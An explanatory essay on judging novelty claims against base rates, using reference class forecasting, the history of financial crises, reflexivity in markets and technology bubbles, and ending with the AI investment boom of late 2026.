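# Telling justified "this time is different" claims from special pleading

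## What a "this time is different" claim says, and when it is special pleading

Someone who makes a "this time is different" claim, or novelty claim, argues that a case differs from earlier similar ones in a way that makes their outcomes a poor guide to what will happen this time. In October 1929 the economist Irving Fisher said that American share prices had reached a permanently high plateau, and the market crashed within weeks. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard argued that a nuclear chain reaction could release far more energy than any chemical process had, and by the end of 1942 scientists had produced one in Chicago.

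Both men asked their listeners to set aside a long record. It is easy to say in hindsight which of them had a good reason, but hard to tell beforehand, because someone with a good reason and someone with an excuse use much the same words.

### The basic terms

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the present one to predict it. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. For a student who wants to know whether she will hand in her thesis on time, a natural reference class is last year's students in the same programme. If twelve of those fifteen students were late, the base rate of lateness is 80%.

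She can now forecast in two ways. With the inside view, she predicts from the details of her own case, such as the chapters left to write, the pages she manages in a week, and the holiday in April. With the outside view, she predicts from the statistics of the reference class, without trying to imagine how her own spring will go. Bent Flyvbjerg (2012) uses the thesis example in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, and writes that the average over ten to fifteen of last year's students would give her a much better forecast than her own plan.

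The two views can work together. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asks the reader to guess a woman's height knowing only that she lives in New York City. The best guess is the city's average for women. If the reader then learns that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, the guess should move up from that average.

Special pleading is claiming an exception to a rule without giving a relevant and checkable reason for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a citizen who believes that everyone has a duty to help the police, whoever the suspect is, but plans to claim ignorance if officers ask about the neighbors. Most rules have exceptions, so wanting one is not a fault, but this citizen's case differs from everyone else's only in being the citizen's own, which is not a relevant reason.

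### How the outside view earned its standing

In the 1970s Kahneman put together a team to write a high school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as the others, said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever taught from it.

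Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and says it should not count as evidence for the outside view. The story is telling because Fox already knew the statistics but had not connected them with his own forecast.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) made the general argument in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department. They gave the name "planning fallacy" to the habit of underestimating how long a project will take, even after years of missed deadlines. Part of their explanation is that small chances of delay add up. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no union strikes and the weather holds. Each setback is unlikely, but ten independent setbacks with a 5% chance apiece make a 40% chance of at least one. A planner who works through the project's details has to think of all ten. Looking up how long such buildings usually take avoids this, because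 those figures already include the delays.

They did not want forecasters to throw the details away. Suppose a publisher's instinct is that a novel will sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. How far the forecast should move back toward 4,000 depends on how good such instincts are. If the publisher can pick the better seller out of two manuscripts 80% of the time, a rough index of accuracy is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where coin-tossing scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 1. The corrected forecast is then

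4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

The forecast would equal the average at an index of 0 and the publisher's intuitive estimate at an index of 1. So anyone who departs from a base rate is also making a claim, usually unstated, about how well this kind of judgment has predicted this kind of outcome. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically.

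Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) describe how people know that their predictions are usually unrealistic, yet believe the next one is realistic. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, likewise found that people strongly tend to treat each decision as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Uniqueness bias is now the name for planners' tendency to see their own case as more unusual than it is. Because people feel that they are the exception whether or not they are, the feeling is close to worthless as evidence.

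The idea moved from psychology into public budgets through reference class forecasting, a formal version of the outside view. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) reports that road projects had cost on average 20.4% more to build than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and rail projects 44.7% more, with no improvement over seventy years of data. In his method, the forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, and then places the new project in the distribution. The class for roads held 172 completed projects, 80% of which had overrun by no more than 32%. Planners of a motorway forecast to cost £100 million should therefore ask for £132 million if they will accept only a 20% risk of going over budget, or £115 million if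 they will accept a 50% risk.

The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, and the first recorded use came that October, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added a 25% allowance, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup instead applied the 57% uplift for rail and got £400 million. Flyvbjerg, who devised the method, was writing years before any tram ran, so the Edinburgh figures show how the method works but not whether it forecast well.

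His rule lets managers use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on the earlier projects. The promoters in Edinburgh were therefore free to claim an exception, and they knew what sort of evidence they needed. Ove Arup looked for grounds to reduce the uplift there and found them weak.

### Where precedent runs out

Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes. This limitation hardly matters for most tramlines, but it is serious for novelty claims because every first occurrence lacks a precedent. For example, a forecaster in 1900 who consulted the record of powered airplane flights would have found a base rate of zero.

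Kahneman and Tversky described some questions as "essentially unique", such as when a cure for leukemia would be found, and offered a partial solution. The cost of developing a novel product may have no good comparison, but the percentage by which the project will exceed its budget can still be compared with overruns on other development projects.

They also considered the complaint that a forecaster who always leans toward the average will almost never predict anything exceptional. They agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly flagging many other cases. This is a good answer for a publisher, who makes hundreds of forecasts and can tolerate missing a bestseller. It is less satisfactory where one missed exception would do more harm than a hundred false alarms, though even there the sensible response is to prepare for the exception while still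 judging it unlikely.

It can also be hard to decide which reference class to use. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that an event's probability can change with how we classify it. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) shows how serious this problem can be for forecasts about self-improving AI, using an exchange he calls "reference class tennis". One forum user had classed the idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. The economist Robin Hanson had classed it with jumps in the rate of growth, along with farming and industry, and arrived at an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky's own candidates were the origin of life and the arrival of human design, after which nothing went on as before.

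He argues that the outside view works when there are plenty of past cases and the new case resembles them as closely as they resemble one another. For example, a student who planned to finish her last three assignments about ten days early, but finished them one or two days early, will probably do the same with the next one. A handful of growth spurts spread over half a billion years meets these conditions much less well. Hanson objected in the comments that he had never meant his projection to end the argument.

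In an earlier mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, suggested that even if an event resembles nothing else, one could collect past predictions of supposedly unique events and count how many came true. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who builds a class to order already has an idea of what it will contain. Hanson granted the risk of bias but thought the inside view so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually improve on it. The planning research supports him for cases that resemble planning, but he is extrapolating for cases less like it. Yudkowsky's alternative, reasoning directly about causes, also has a weakness, since the textbook team went wrong by reasoning in detail about its own case.

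Some of the confusion comes from the term "outside view." *Taboo "Outside View"* (Daniel Kokotajlo, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021) lists things that people had taken to calling by that name, including deference to experts, extrapolated trends and the feeling that an idea sounds too weird. That feeling, as when someone says an idea "sounds like science fiction," is not a base rate. Kokotajlo accepts all of these as tools, but he objects that the shared name gives them the credibility of reference class forecasting, the only one of the methods called the outside view that the planning research tested.

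### The four parts of a novelty claim

A complete novelty claim has four parts, and each can be right or wrong independently of the others:

1. the class that the case supposedly leaves;
2. the difference between the case and the rest of that class;
3. the mechanism, meaning the chain of causes by which the difference changes the outcome;
4. the outcome that will follow instead.

The thesis student, whose predecessors were late twelve times out of fifteen, says she will finish by the first of June because she already has all her data. She says last year's students were late because they had to collect theirs. This is a good novelty claim because her supervisor can check it by looking at her data and asking last year's students what took them so long. If it was the writing, she still differs from them, but the difference is no reason to expect her to finish on time.

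The student is special pleading if she leaves out either the difference or the mechanism, because she is then asking for an exception without justifying it. If she says only that she means it this time, she has given no difference that anybody could check, and last year's students presumably meant it too. If she says that her thesis is the only one about lighthouses, the difference is real, but she has given no mechanism connecting lighthouses with punctuality.

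It also matters when a reason is given. Suppose the supervisor replies that four of last year's late students also had their data from the start, and she answers that hers is cleaner. That may be true, but she found this reason only after the first one failed, and she would probably have found another whatever the supervisor had said. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an ad hoc rescue, and gives the example of a believer in vitamin C who hears that the tablets failed to prevent a cold and decides that they must have been bad tablets. A late reason can still be true, but it needs some support besides its usefulness to the person giving it. In both examples somebody could get that support, by opening the data files or testing the tablets.

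The class and the outcome also matter, though less obviously. A speaker who never names the class can switch to another when the comparison goes badly, and one who predicts only that "everything will change" can never turn out to be wrong.

Refusing every exception also needs a defense. The opposite error to special pleading is the fallacy of accident, which is applying a generalization as if it had no exceptions. For example, people should keep their promises, but not a promise to return a knife to a man who wants to attack his neighbors with it. Someone who answers a novelty claim with "people always say that" is asserting that the case belongs in a particular class and that none of its peculiarities affects the outcome. That is easy to defend when the class is fifteen theses from the same department. When it is three or four loosely similar events from all of history, using the base rate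 needs nearly as much justification as departing from it.

The question matters for AI because people disagree about whether history is a good guide to its effects. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a forum post from August 2025, argues that historical base rates for what one person can achieve no longer apply, and many people share that view. Those who call AI a normal technology expect it to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Forecasters still differ widely on the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and governments and companies have to act before anyone can settle which side is engaged in special pleading.

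People offer eight kinds of evidence for novelty claims, or against them:

- the record of past novelty claims, in finance and elsewhere;
- mechanisms that the earlier cases lacked;
- existence proofs, which are actual instances, natural or made, showing that a thing is physically possible;
- working prototypes;
- measured trends;
- effects that observers have already seen in the world;
- near-term predictions that could fail;
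- testimony, often from people with something to gain.

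## The record of novelty claims in financial crises

The best-known record of failed novelty claims comes from finance. *This Time Is Different* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2009) traces government defaults, banking panics and bouts of inflation in 66 countries over up to eight centuries. Its title comes from what experts tend to say shortly before a crash.

### How Reinhart and Rogoff counted crises

They wanted a long record because most economists used a short one. Reinhart (2008) complains in *Eight Hundred Years of Financial Folly* that studies comparing countries typically used data starting in 1980. An event that is rare over three decades may be fairly common over a longer span.

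To cover several centuries they needed definitions that would work for kings as well as for finance ministers. They set these out in the book's opening chapter, which they also released on its own as *This Time It's Different* (2009):

- An inflation crisis is a year in which prices rise by 20% or more.
- A currency crash is a year in which a currency depreciates by 15% or more against the dollar or another anchor currency, such as the pound.
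- A banking crisis begins when runs force at least one bank to close, merge or pass into public hands. If there are no runs, it begins when an important institution closes, merges or needs large-scale government help and others follow it.
- A government defaults when it misses a payment of interest or principal, or makes its creditors accept worse terms than the original ones. The default is external if the debt falls under foreign law and domestic if it falls under the country's own.

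For the era of metal coins, they also recorded debasements, in which a ruler cut the coins' metal content by 5% or more.

The cut-offs are partly a matter of judgment. Reinhart and Rogoff had used 40% for inflation in earlier work on the postwar period, but median inflation was only 0.5% a year between 1500 and 1799, against 5% after 1914, so a much smaller rise would have been a shock. They report that most of their inflation crises would still count at a threshold of 15% or 25%. The dates of banking crises are less certain. Figures for bad loans and bank shares are missing for most of the period, so they relied on earlier studies and the financial press. A bank is often in trouble long before it closes, and for many episodes nobody can say when the crisis ended.

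*Banking Crises* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2008) counts 12 banking crises in Britain since 1800, 13 in the United States and 15 in France. Advanced economies averaged 7.2 crises each and spent 7.2% of their years in one. Emerging economies averaged only 2.8 crises, partly because many of them became independent late, but they spent a similar 8.3% of their years in crisis. *Banking Crises* acknowledges that it probably misses some early crises in these countries. Only Portugal, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium avoided a banking crisis from 1945 to 2007, and three of those four were carrying out massive bailouts in 2008.

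Government defaults come in waves. In *From Financial Crash to Debt Crisis*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2011) widened the sample to 70 countries and found 290 banking crises and 209 defaults between 1800 and 2009. The defaults clustered during the Napoleonic War, from the 1820s to the late 1840s, in the two decades after the early 1870s, from the Great Depression to the early 1950s, and in the 1980s and 1990s. Nearly half of all countries were in default at times during both the 1820s–1840s wave and the wave that began in the Depression.

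Some readers will know Reinhart and Rogoff for a spreadsheet error in a different paper, *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), on public debt and economic growth. That error does not affect these counts.

### The syndrome, and why quiet years encourage it

Reinhart and Rogoff define the "this time is different" syndrome as the firm belief that financial crises happen to other people, in other countries and at other times. People who hold this belief think they are smarter than their predecessors and have learned from past mistakes. They also think the old rules for valuing assets no longer apply and that the present boom, unlike earlier ones, rests on sound policy and new technology.

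The belief that "this time is different" comes partly from the long gaps between crises. Major defaults usually come years or decades apart, and Reinhart and Rogoff (2008), in an earlier paper also called *This Time is Different*, argue that these gaps create the illusion among investors and policymakers. Advanced economies have each had a banking crisis roughly once every thirty years. If crises struck at random at that rate, a country would have a 36% chance of going thirty years without one, long enough to span a banker's whole career. Reinhart and Rogoff read the absence of large defaults between 2003 and 2009 as a typical lull, and Greece restructured its debts in 2012.

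Banks are fragile because they borrow money that depositors can withdraw at any time and lend it out for years. A bank can pay the depositors who leave if most of them stay, but if they all withdraw at once, it has to sell its loans at a deep discount and may fail. The same bank with the same loans can therefore thrive or collapse depending on what depositors expect each other to do. Governments run the same risk, as does anyone who funds long-term investments with short-term borrowing. Reinhart and Rogoff suggest that during a boom people mistake the good outcome for proof that circumstances have permanently changed. But a fragile system can stay calm for years, so a decade without a crisis is weak evidence that the danger has gone.

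### Four episodes

Crises in different centuries tend to follow the same course, which Reinhart and Rogoff (2012) describe in *Causes of Financial Crises Past and Present*. It starts with an innovation, which need not be a fraud and may be a machine such as the steam engine or a financial product such as the junk bond. Early investors do extremely well, others rush in with borrowed money, and as prices rise they come to believe that the rules have changed. When prices stop rising, the most indebted firms fail, the survivors cut back their lending, and the economy shrinks.

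Irving Fisher had reasons for claiming in 1929 that share prices had reached a "permanently high plateau." According to the economists McGrattan and Prescott, he relied on strong company earnings, fewer industrial disputes, and heavy investment in research and other intangible assets. His reasoning implied that companies would go on earning more, so their shares deserved higher prices. He may have been right about their value. McGrattan and Prescott argue that the market was undervalued at its 1929 peak. Bierman, of Cornell University, thinks it was not obviously overvalued and notes that the largest losses came in the two years after the October crash.

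Fisher's reasons, however, had no bearing on how people were paying for their shares. In the 1920s a buyer could put down 10–20% of the price and borrow the rest, according to *Oh Yeah?*, an article on the investment blog Novel Investor. Someone who puts down 10% loses the whole stake if the price falls by 10%. The lender may then sell the shares to recover the loan, which pushes the price down further and can wipe out other borrowers. Leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold more assets, cannot explain the whole fall of about 85% over three years, since the Depression was also destroying the earnings that Fisher had counted on. But good earnings had not made the borrowing any safer. Fisher lost eleven million dollars, after making about ten million in the boom.

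**Latin America in the 1980s.** Western banks lent heavily to developing countries in the 1970s, largely using deposits from oil exporters. Reinhart and Rogoff list the grounds for confidence: commodity prices were high, interest rates were low, governments had skilled technocrats, and the money was going into productive infrastructure. Lending had also changed since the 1920s and 1930s, when these countries borrowed by selling bonds. Individual banks now held large blocks of the debt, so each had a good reason to check how the borrowers were spending the money. Latin America had gone almost a generation without a new default.

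But the interest on these loans typically rose and fell with short-term rates, and bank monitoring could not prevent that. In the early 1980s the rich countries raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation. Demand for raw materials collapsed, some commodity prices fell by 70% or more, and the borrowers owed more interest just as they were earning fewer dollars. Mexico defaulted in August 1982, and well over a dozen other large emerging markets followed, including Argentina, Brazil and Nigeria.

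In the 1990s lenders argued the opposite. The debts were now bonds, with so many holders that renegotiation would be very difficult, so lenders expected governments to hesitate to default. Mexico fell into crisis in December 1994, and Argentina defaulted on $95 billion in 2001. If people can cite both bank loans and bonds as reasons a country will repay, the form of the debt probably has little to do with whether it does.

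**East Asia in 1997.** Investors in East Asia had a better case. Governments there ran cautious budgets, households saved a great deal, and most of the borrowing was private, unlike in Latin America, where overborrowed governments had defaulted. Most currencies also kept a nearly fixed rate against the dollar, which seemed to make investments safe. People also said that Asian countries never had financial crises, although inflation in Indonesia had reached 940% in 1966.

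The fixed exchange rates were the weak point. A Thai company that borrows dollars and earns baht owes twice as many baht if the baht loses half its value, however careful the finance ministry has been. Thailand's authorities lost huge sums defending the baht, partly through secret currency deals, and the defense failed in the summer of 1997. Korea and Indonesia were soon asking the International Monetary Fund for rescue loans too. Short-term borrowing makes a panic more likely because lenders can refuse to renew their loans. Reinhart and Rogoff found that, across emerging markets since 1970, the short-term share of foreign debt roughly doubled ahead of banking crises, from 12% to 24%.

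**American housing before 2008.** By the early 2000s, most economists in rich countries regarded financial crises as mainly a problem for emerging markets, a consensus that Gourinchas (2013) dates to the mid-1970s. Gordon Brown, as Britain's finance minister, repeatedly claimed to have found a way to end boom and bust (*Eight Centuries of Financial Folly*, The American Interest, 2009). In the United States, house prices had doubled. Analysts attributed this to steady inflows of foreign capital and to financial innovation, above all securitization, in which banks bundle mortgages and sell claims on the bundle to investors. They argued that securitization would spread the risk once held by a single bank among many investors.

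Securitization spread the mortgages as far as Germany and Japan, but households still owed just as much. Lenders had lent more than a trillion dollars to subprime borrowers, the least creditworthy in the country. Once house prices fell, investors could not tell which bundles of mortgages were sound, so the bundles became very hard to sell. Investment banks had bought many of them with loans they had to renew every few days, which left the banks as exposed to a run as any nineteenth-century bank.

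This episode also tested the outside view before the outcome was known. In January 2008, eight months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, *Is the 2007 U.S. Sub-Prime Financial Crisis So Different?* (Reinhart and Rogoff 2008) compared the United States with 18 earlier postwar banking crises in rich countries. American house prices had risen more than in the run-up to the five worst of those crises, and the country was borrowing unusually heavily from abroad, although its public debt had grown more slowly than average. Reinhart and Rogoff allowed that low inflation and a floating currency might help, but wrote that if the country escaped a significant and protracted slowdown, it would be either very lucky or even more "special" than most optimists thought. The worst financial crisis since the Depression followed. This is only one success, and since the trouble had started in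 the summer of 2007, they were forecasting how bad the crisis would be, not whether one would come.

### Why the record cannot give a failure rate

All four episodes are famous because they ended badly. Reinhart and Rogoff started with crises and looked at what people had said before them, so they have no matching list of times when people said "this time is different" and nothing went wrong. The abstract's claim that the book "proves that premise wrong" is therefore too strong.

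Suppose there are a hundred booms, and in ninety of them some expert announces a new era. Thirty of the booms end in a crisis, and all thirty are among the ninety. A historian who studies only the crises will find a failed novelty claim before every one of them, but will miss the sixty claims that no crisis followed.

Economists have studied how often booms and reforms were followed by crises, though not how often novelty claims were. Reinhart and Rogoff cite a study by Enrique Mendoza and Marco Terrones, who found that credit booms preceded most crises in emerging markets but that not all credit booms ended in a crisis. They also report that between 1960 and 2007 the chance of a banking crisis was 18.4% in the years around a surge of foreign capital, compared with 13.2% overall. A surge is therefore a warning sign, but a fairly weak one. Financial liberalization, meaning the removal of controls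 on banks and capital, looks more dangerous. Most liberalizations in the 1980s and 1990s coincided with a crisis of some kind, and Canada's was one of the few that went smoothly.

Warnings of a crash need the same scrutiny as claims that this time is different. The forecaster Roger Babson became famous for predicting the crash of 1929, but he had also predicted crashes in 1926, 1927 and 1928. To find out how often warnings and novelty claims are right, somebody would have to list them before knowing how they turned out.

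The crises show only that well-informed people can make a novelty claim, back it with true facts and a plausible mechanism, and still be badly wrong.

### Changes that were real

Some novelty claims about finance would have been correct. Reinhart and Rogoff's list of banking crises includes only two that began between 1940 and 1970, in India in 1947 and in Brazil in 1963. A banker who said in 1950 that the age of banking panics was over would have looked right for more than twenty years.

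Reinhart and Rogoff attribute the scarcity of banking crises after the war partly to fast economic growth but more to government controls. Governments restricted what banks could do at home and how freely money could cross borders, which left less room for the lending booms that usually come before a crisis. They began lifting the controls in the early 1970s, and banking crises returned. Since 1800, crises have also been more common in periods when capital moved freely, although Reinhart and Rogoff call their index of capital mobility "admittedly arbitrary." The explanation is plausible but not proven, because the oil shock and the end of fixed exchange rates hit the world economy at about the time the controls were being lifted. Reinhart and Rogoff do not recommend bringing the controls back.

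The other lasting change concerns government debt. France defaulted on its foreign creditors eight times between 1500 and 1800 and has not done so since. Reinhart and Rogoff say that France and several other countries have "graduated" from serial default, whereas hardly any country has graduated from banking crises. A claim that rich countries had changed would therefore have been largely right about their governments' foreign debts but wrong about their banks.

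### Whether the old cause has gone

Unlike the novelties of 1929, the 1970s, the 1990s and the 2000s, the postwar controls acted on what had made earlier booms collapse. Company earnings, watchful lenders, balanced budgets and bundled mortgages were real differences, but borrowers would still be ruined if prices fell, interest rates rose, the currency dropped or lenders refused to renew their loans. The same test applies in other fields: whether the cause of the earlier failures has gone, however much else has changed. If five drugs failed because they never reached the brain, a sixth may be a new case if it does reach the brain, but not just because it comes as a tablet.

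The test only works if somebody knows why the earlier cases failed. Economists understand bank runs fairly well, but in many fields people still dispute the causes of past failures. A new arrangement can also create a new danger, as fixed exchange rates did in Asia, and an old cause can return, as it did when governments lifted the postwar controls. Skeptics who cite the record have to explain the earlier failures too. If they argue that the AI investment boom will end in a crash because the dot-com boom did, they have to show that whatever brought down the dot-com boom is also present now.

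## Why markets defeat novelty claims more often than physical technologies do

The failed claims Reinhart and Rogoff collected were all about markets, and the people in a market act on what they believe about it. If enough of them decide that a crash has become unlikely, they borrow more, and a crash becomes more likely, whereas people's beliefs about uranium don't change how it behaves. Nobody has counted failed claims in finance against failed claims in technology, so the argument that they are more common in finance rests on this mechanism and a handful of well-known cases.

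### How beliefs change a market

Reflexivity is the process by which beliefs about a system change that system. The investor George Soros built his account of markets on it. *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) starts from the propositions that people who take part in a situation never understand it perfectly, and that their imperfect views affect the situation because they act on them. They try to understand the world while also trying to change it to their advantage, so what they are trying to understand keeps changing.

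Soros contrasts "It is raining," which is true or false whatever anybody thinks, with "I love you," which the listener's reply may make true or false by altering the speaker's feelings. A claim that a market has become safe is like the second statement, because investors' response to it may change how safe the market is.

In his account, every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. In a property boom, the trend is easy credit, and the misconception is that the value of a house does not depend on how easily people can borrow. Cheap loans bring in more buyers, and prices rise. Fewer borrowers default, since anyone in trouble can sell at a profit. Lenders see the good repayment record, relax their standards and lend more. When prices start to fall, debt is at its highest, and borrowers who have to sell push prices down much faster than they rose.

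The lenders in this story do check the evidence, but their own lending has made it more favorable. Soros says the same of Brazil in the 1970s. Banks judged the country by figures such as its debt relative to national income, and heavy new lending made those figures look better. So evidence gathered during a boom should carry less weight, even when it is accurate.

Soros concedes that his theory of how booms can destroy themselves fails the philosopher Karl Popper's test for science. It does not identify which booms will do so or when, and he acknowledges that many of the loops it describes stop before they have run their course.

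### How calm leads to borrowing

The economist Hyman Minsky sorted borrowers by whether their income covers their debt payments. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year. If that covers the interest and the repayments as they fall due, Minsky calls it hedge finance. If the firm instead has to repay a $100 million loan this year, at 6% interest, it can pay the $6 million of interest but needs a new loan to replace the old one. He calls this speculative finance. If the rate then rises to 12%, the firm owes $12 million in interest and must borrow even to pay that. Minsky calls this Ponzi finance, although the firm may be honest and its business is as good as before.

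Minsky (1992) argues in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* that long prosperity moves an economy from hedge borrowing toward speculative and Ponzi borrowing. Bankers make money by finding new ways to lend, and in good years the risky loans get repaid along with the safe ones. If the authorities then raise interest rates to fight inflation, speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers, many have to sell assets at the same time, and asset values collapse. Latin America's 1982 crisis followed much the same path.

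Believing that a market has become safer can lead investors to borrow more, which leaves them more vulnerable to a fall in prices. For example, an investor with $100 of her own borrows $400 to hold $500 of shares, five times her capital. A 20% fall in prices would wipe her out. After ten quiet years, she decides that the market has become safer and borrows $1,900 to hold $2,000 of shares, twenty times her capital, so a 5% fall would now wipe her out.

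She may even be right about the market. Suppose the worst fall in a typical decade used to be 15%, and better regulation has cut it to 8%. A 15% fall would have cost her $75 at her old leverage, but an 8% fall at her new leverage would lose $160, which is all of her own money and $60 of her lender's.

Small falls hurt more too. If her lender limits her shares to twenty times her capital, a 2% fall leaves her with $60 of capital and $1,960 of shares, and she has to sell $760 worth to get back within the limit. With a limit of five times, the same fall would make her sell $40 worth. When thousands of investors have acted on the same claim and are in her position, their sales drive prices down further, and the worst case may no longer be 8%.

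The economist Robert Lucas found a related problem in government policy. In past data, years of higher inflation tended to be years of lower unemployment, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. Economists' models implied that a government could accept permanently higher inflation and get permanently lower unemployment in return. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, gave a reason why this would fail. A seller who sees her own price rise cannot tell at once whether customers want more of her goods or whether all prices are rising, so she produces more to be on the safe side. In simplified form,

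output = normal output + b × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose b is 0.5, people expect inflation of 2%, and it turns out to be 4%. Output rises 1% above normal, and a statistician records that 4% inflation goes with higher output. The government then aims for 4% every year. Sellers come to expect it, the bracket shrinks to zero, and output goes back to normal with inflation still at 4%. The statistician's figures were correct, but the pattern lasted only as long as nobody relied on it. (Keynesian economists dispute how much of the 1970s this explains.)

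This problem, now known as the Lucas critique, also counts against careless use of the outside view. A base rate for bank failures collected while bankers feared panics may not hold once they stop fearing them. Lucas still thought that the models of his day forecast well over short periods, and that economists could estimate how people would respond to a policy if the government announced the rule and stuck to it.

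### What belief cannot change

Physical laws do not change when people discover or use them. Splitting one uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electron volts, whereas burning one carbon atom releases about 4 electron volts. Those figures were the same in 1900, when nobody knew them, as in 1945. Soros makes this point with airplanes, whose invention did not alter the laws of aerodynamics. Many physical claims still fail. In 1989, two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and other laboratories could not reproduce it. The claim failed because it was wrong, and it would have failed even if nobody had believed it.

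To earn more than an ordinary return, an investor also has to be right about something that most other buyers have missed. If everybody believes that a company will do well, they bid up its shares until the good news is already in the price. An engineer doesn't have this difficulty, because a correct design works no matter how many people agree with it.

The contrast is less clear for predictions about when someone will build a technology. The atomic bomb existed by 1945 because governments believed the physicists and paid for an enormous project. If governments had been skeptical, fission would still have released the same energy per nucleus, but the bomb might have taken another decade.

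### Right about the technology, wrong about the shares

British railway promoters in the 1840s said that steam would transform travel and trade, and they were right. Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845. In the mid-1840s Parliament approved more than 8,000 miles of new line, when only about 2,000 miles were in operation. By 1850 trains were running on about 6,000 miles of track, and the shares had fallen about two-thirds from their peak.

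Many investors had put down only a small deposit on each share and owed the rest on demand. When the companies began digging, they called for the money, and shareholders had to sell some shares to pay for the others. The new lines also competed for the same passengers, who got cheap, fast trains partly at the shareholders' expense.

The dot-com boom went the same way. The Nasdaq index, which included most of the new internet companies, rose about fivefold between 1995 and March 2000, then fell 78% by October 2002. Investors who bought at the peak because they expected the internet to be huge were right about its growth, but they did not break even until 2015, by which time the number of people online had grown from about 400 million to about 3 billion. Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, roughly tripled its annual sales between 2000 and 2025, but its shares did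 not return to their 2000 peak until December 2025.

Exaggeration played a part. Telecom executives laid cable on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, which is still very fast, but the companies had borrowed on the expectation of the higher rate.

Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation with two fellow economists, concludes that the internet was a very big technology but that the companies that spent heavily on it did not capture much of the gains. An investment claim requires everything the technology claim does, plus four conditions that can each fail even if the technology works. Customers have to pay the companies that built it, competitors must not drive the price down to cost, the loans must not fall due before the revenue arrives, and the share price must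 not already reflect all this.

### Forecasts that people make true or false

Belief can also determine whether a forecast about technology comes true. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, a pace he later changed to every two years. The forecast worked partly as a schedule. From the 1990s the chip industry published roadmaps with a date for each new generation. A firm that made printing machines for chips could spend heavily on the next generation because it expected the chemical suppliers and the designers to be ready at the same time, and each of them feared being late.

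Agreement among firms helped with problems that depended on money and coordination, but it could not change physical limits. The 2001 roadmap projected that chips would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010. Clock speeds leveled off well short of that in the mid-2000s because faster chips got too hot.

A predicted harm may not happen because people believe the warning and act on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is now slowly recovering. A NASA simulation found that without controls, two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. It would be a mistake to count the warning as a false alarm, because Molina and Rowland were predicting what would happen if people kept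 releasing the gases, and people stopped releasing them.

The Year 2000 problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored the year as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little broke. Skeptics point out that Italy prepared much less and also had few failures. But some unrepaired machines had failed when engineers set their clocks forward, and Italy used a lot of software that people elsewhere had already fixed. Probably the fault was real and some of the money was wasted.

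The claim that a disaster didn't happen only because people acted can be used to defend any false alarm, so it needs independent evidence. That evidence was strong for ozone. In 1987, researchers flew instruments into the hole over Antarctica and found that ozone was lowest where a reactive form of chlorine was highest. For the Year 2000 problem, test machines failed, which shows that the fault existed but not how much harm it would have done.

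### The AI investment boom in late 2026

By November 2026 AI companies had committed to spend at least $3 trillion, mostly on data centers, according to *I'm Not Convinced The AI Bubble Exists* (Raso, 2026). *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (Global Rift, 2026) puts the 2026 spending plans of just four technology giants at more than $740 billion. Investors were getting nervous. *After the Bubble Bursts* (Krugman, 2026) noted on November 8 that shares in the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, were 27% below their peak, and that insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become much more expensive.

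Eleven days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, the largest ever. It had reported a net loss of $104 billion over nine months. The shares opened 34% above the offering price, and the company ended the day worth about $1.76 trillion, by Global Rift's account. A sudden improvement in the models hardly explains why buyers that day paid so much more than investors in the offering had.

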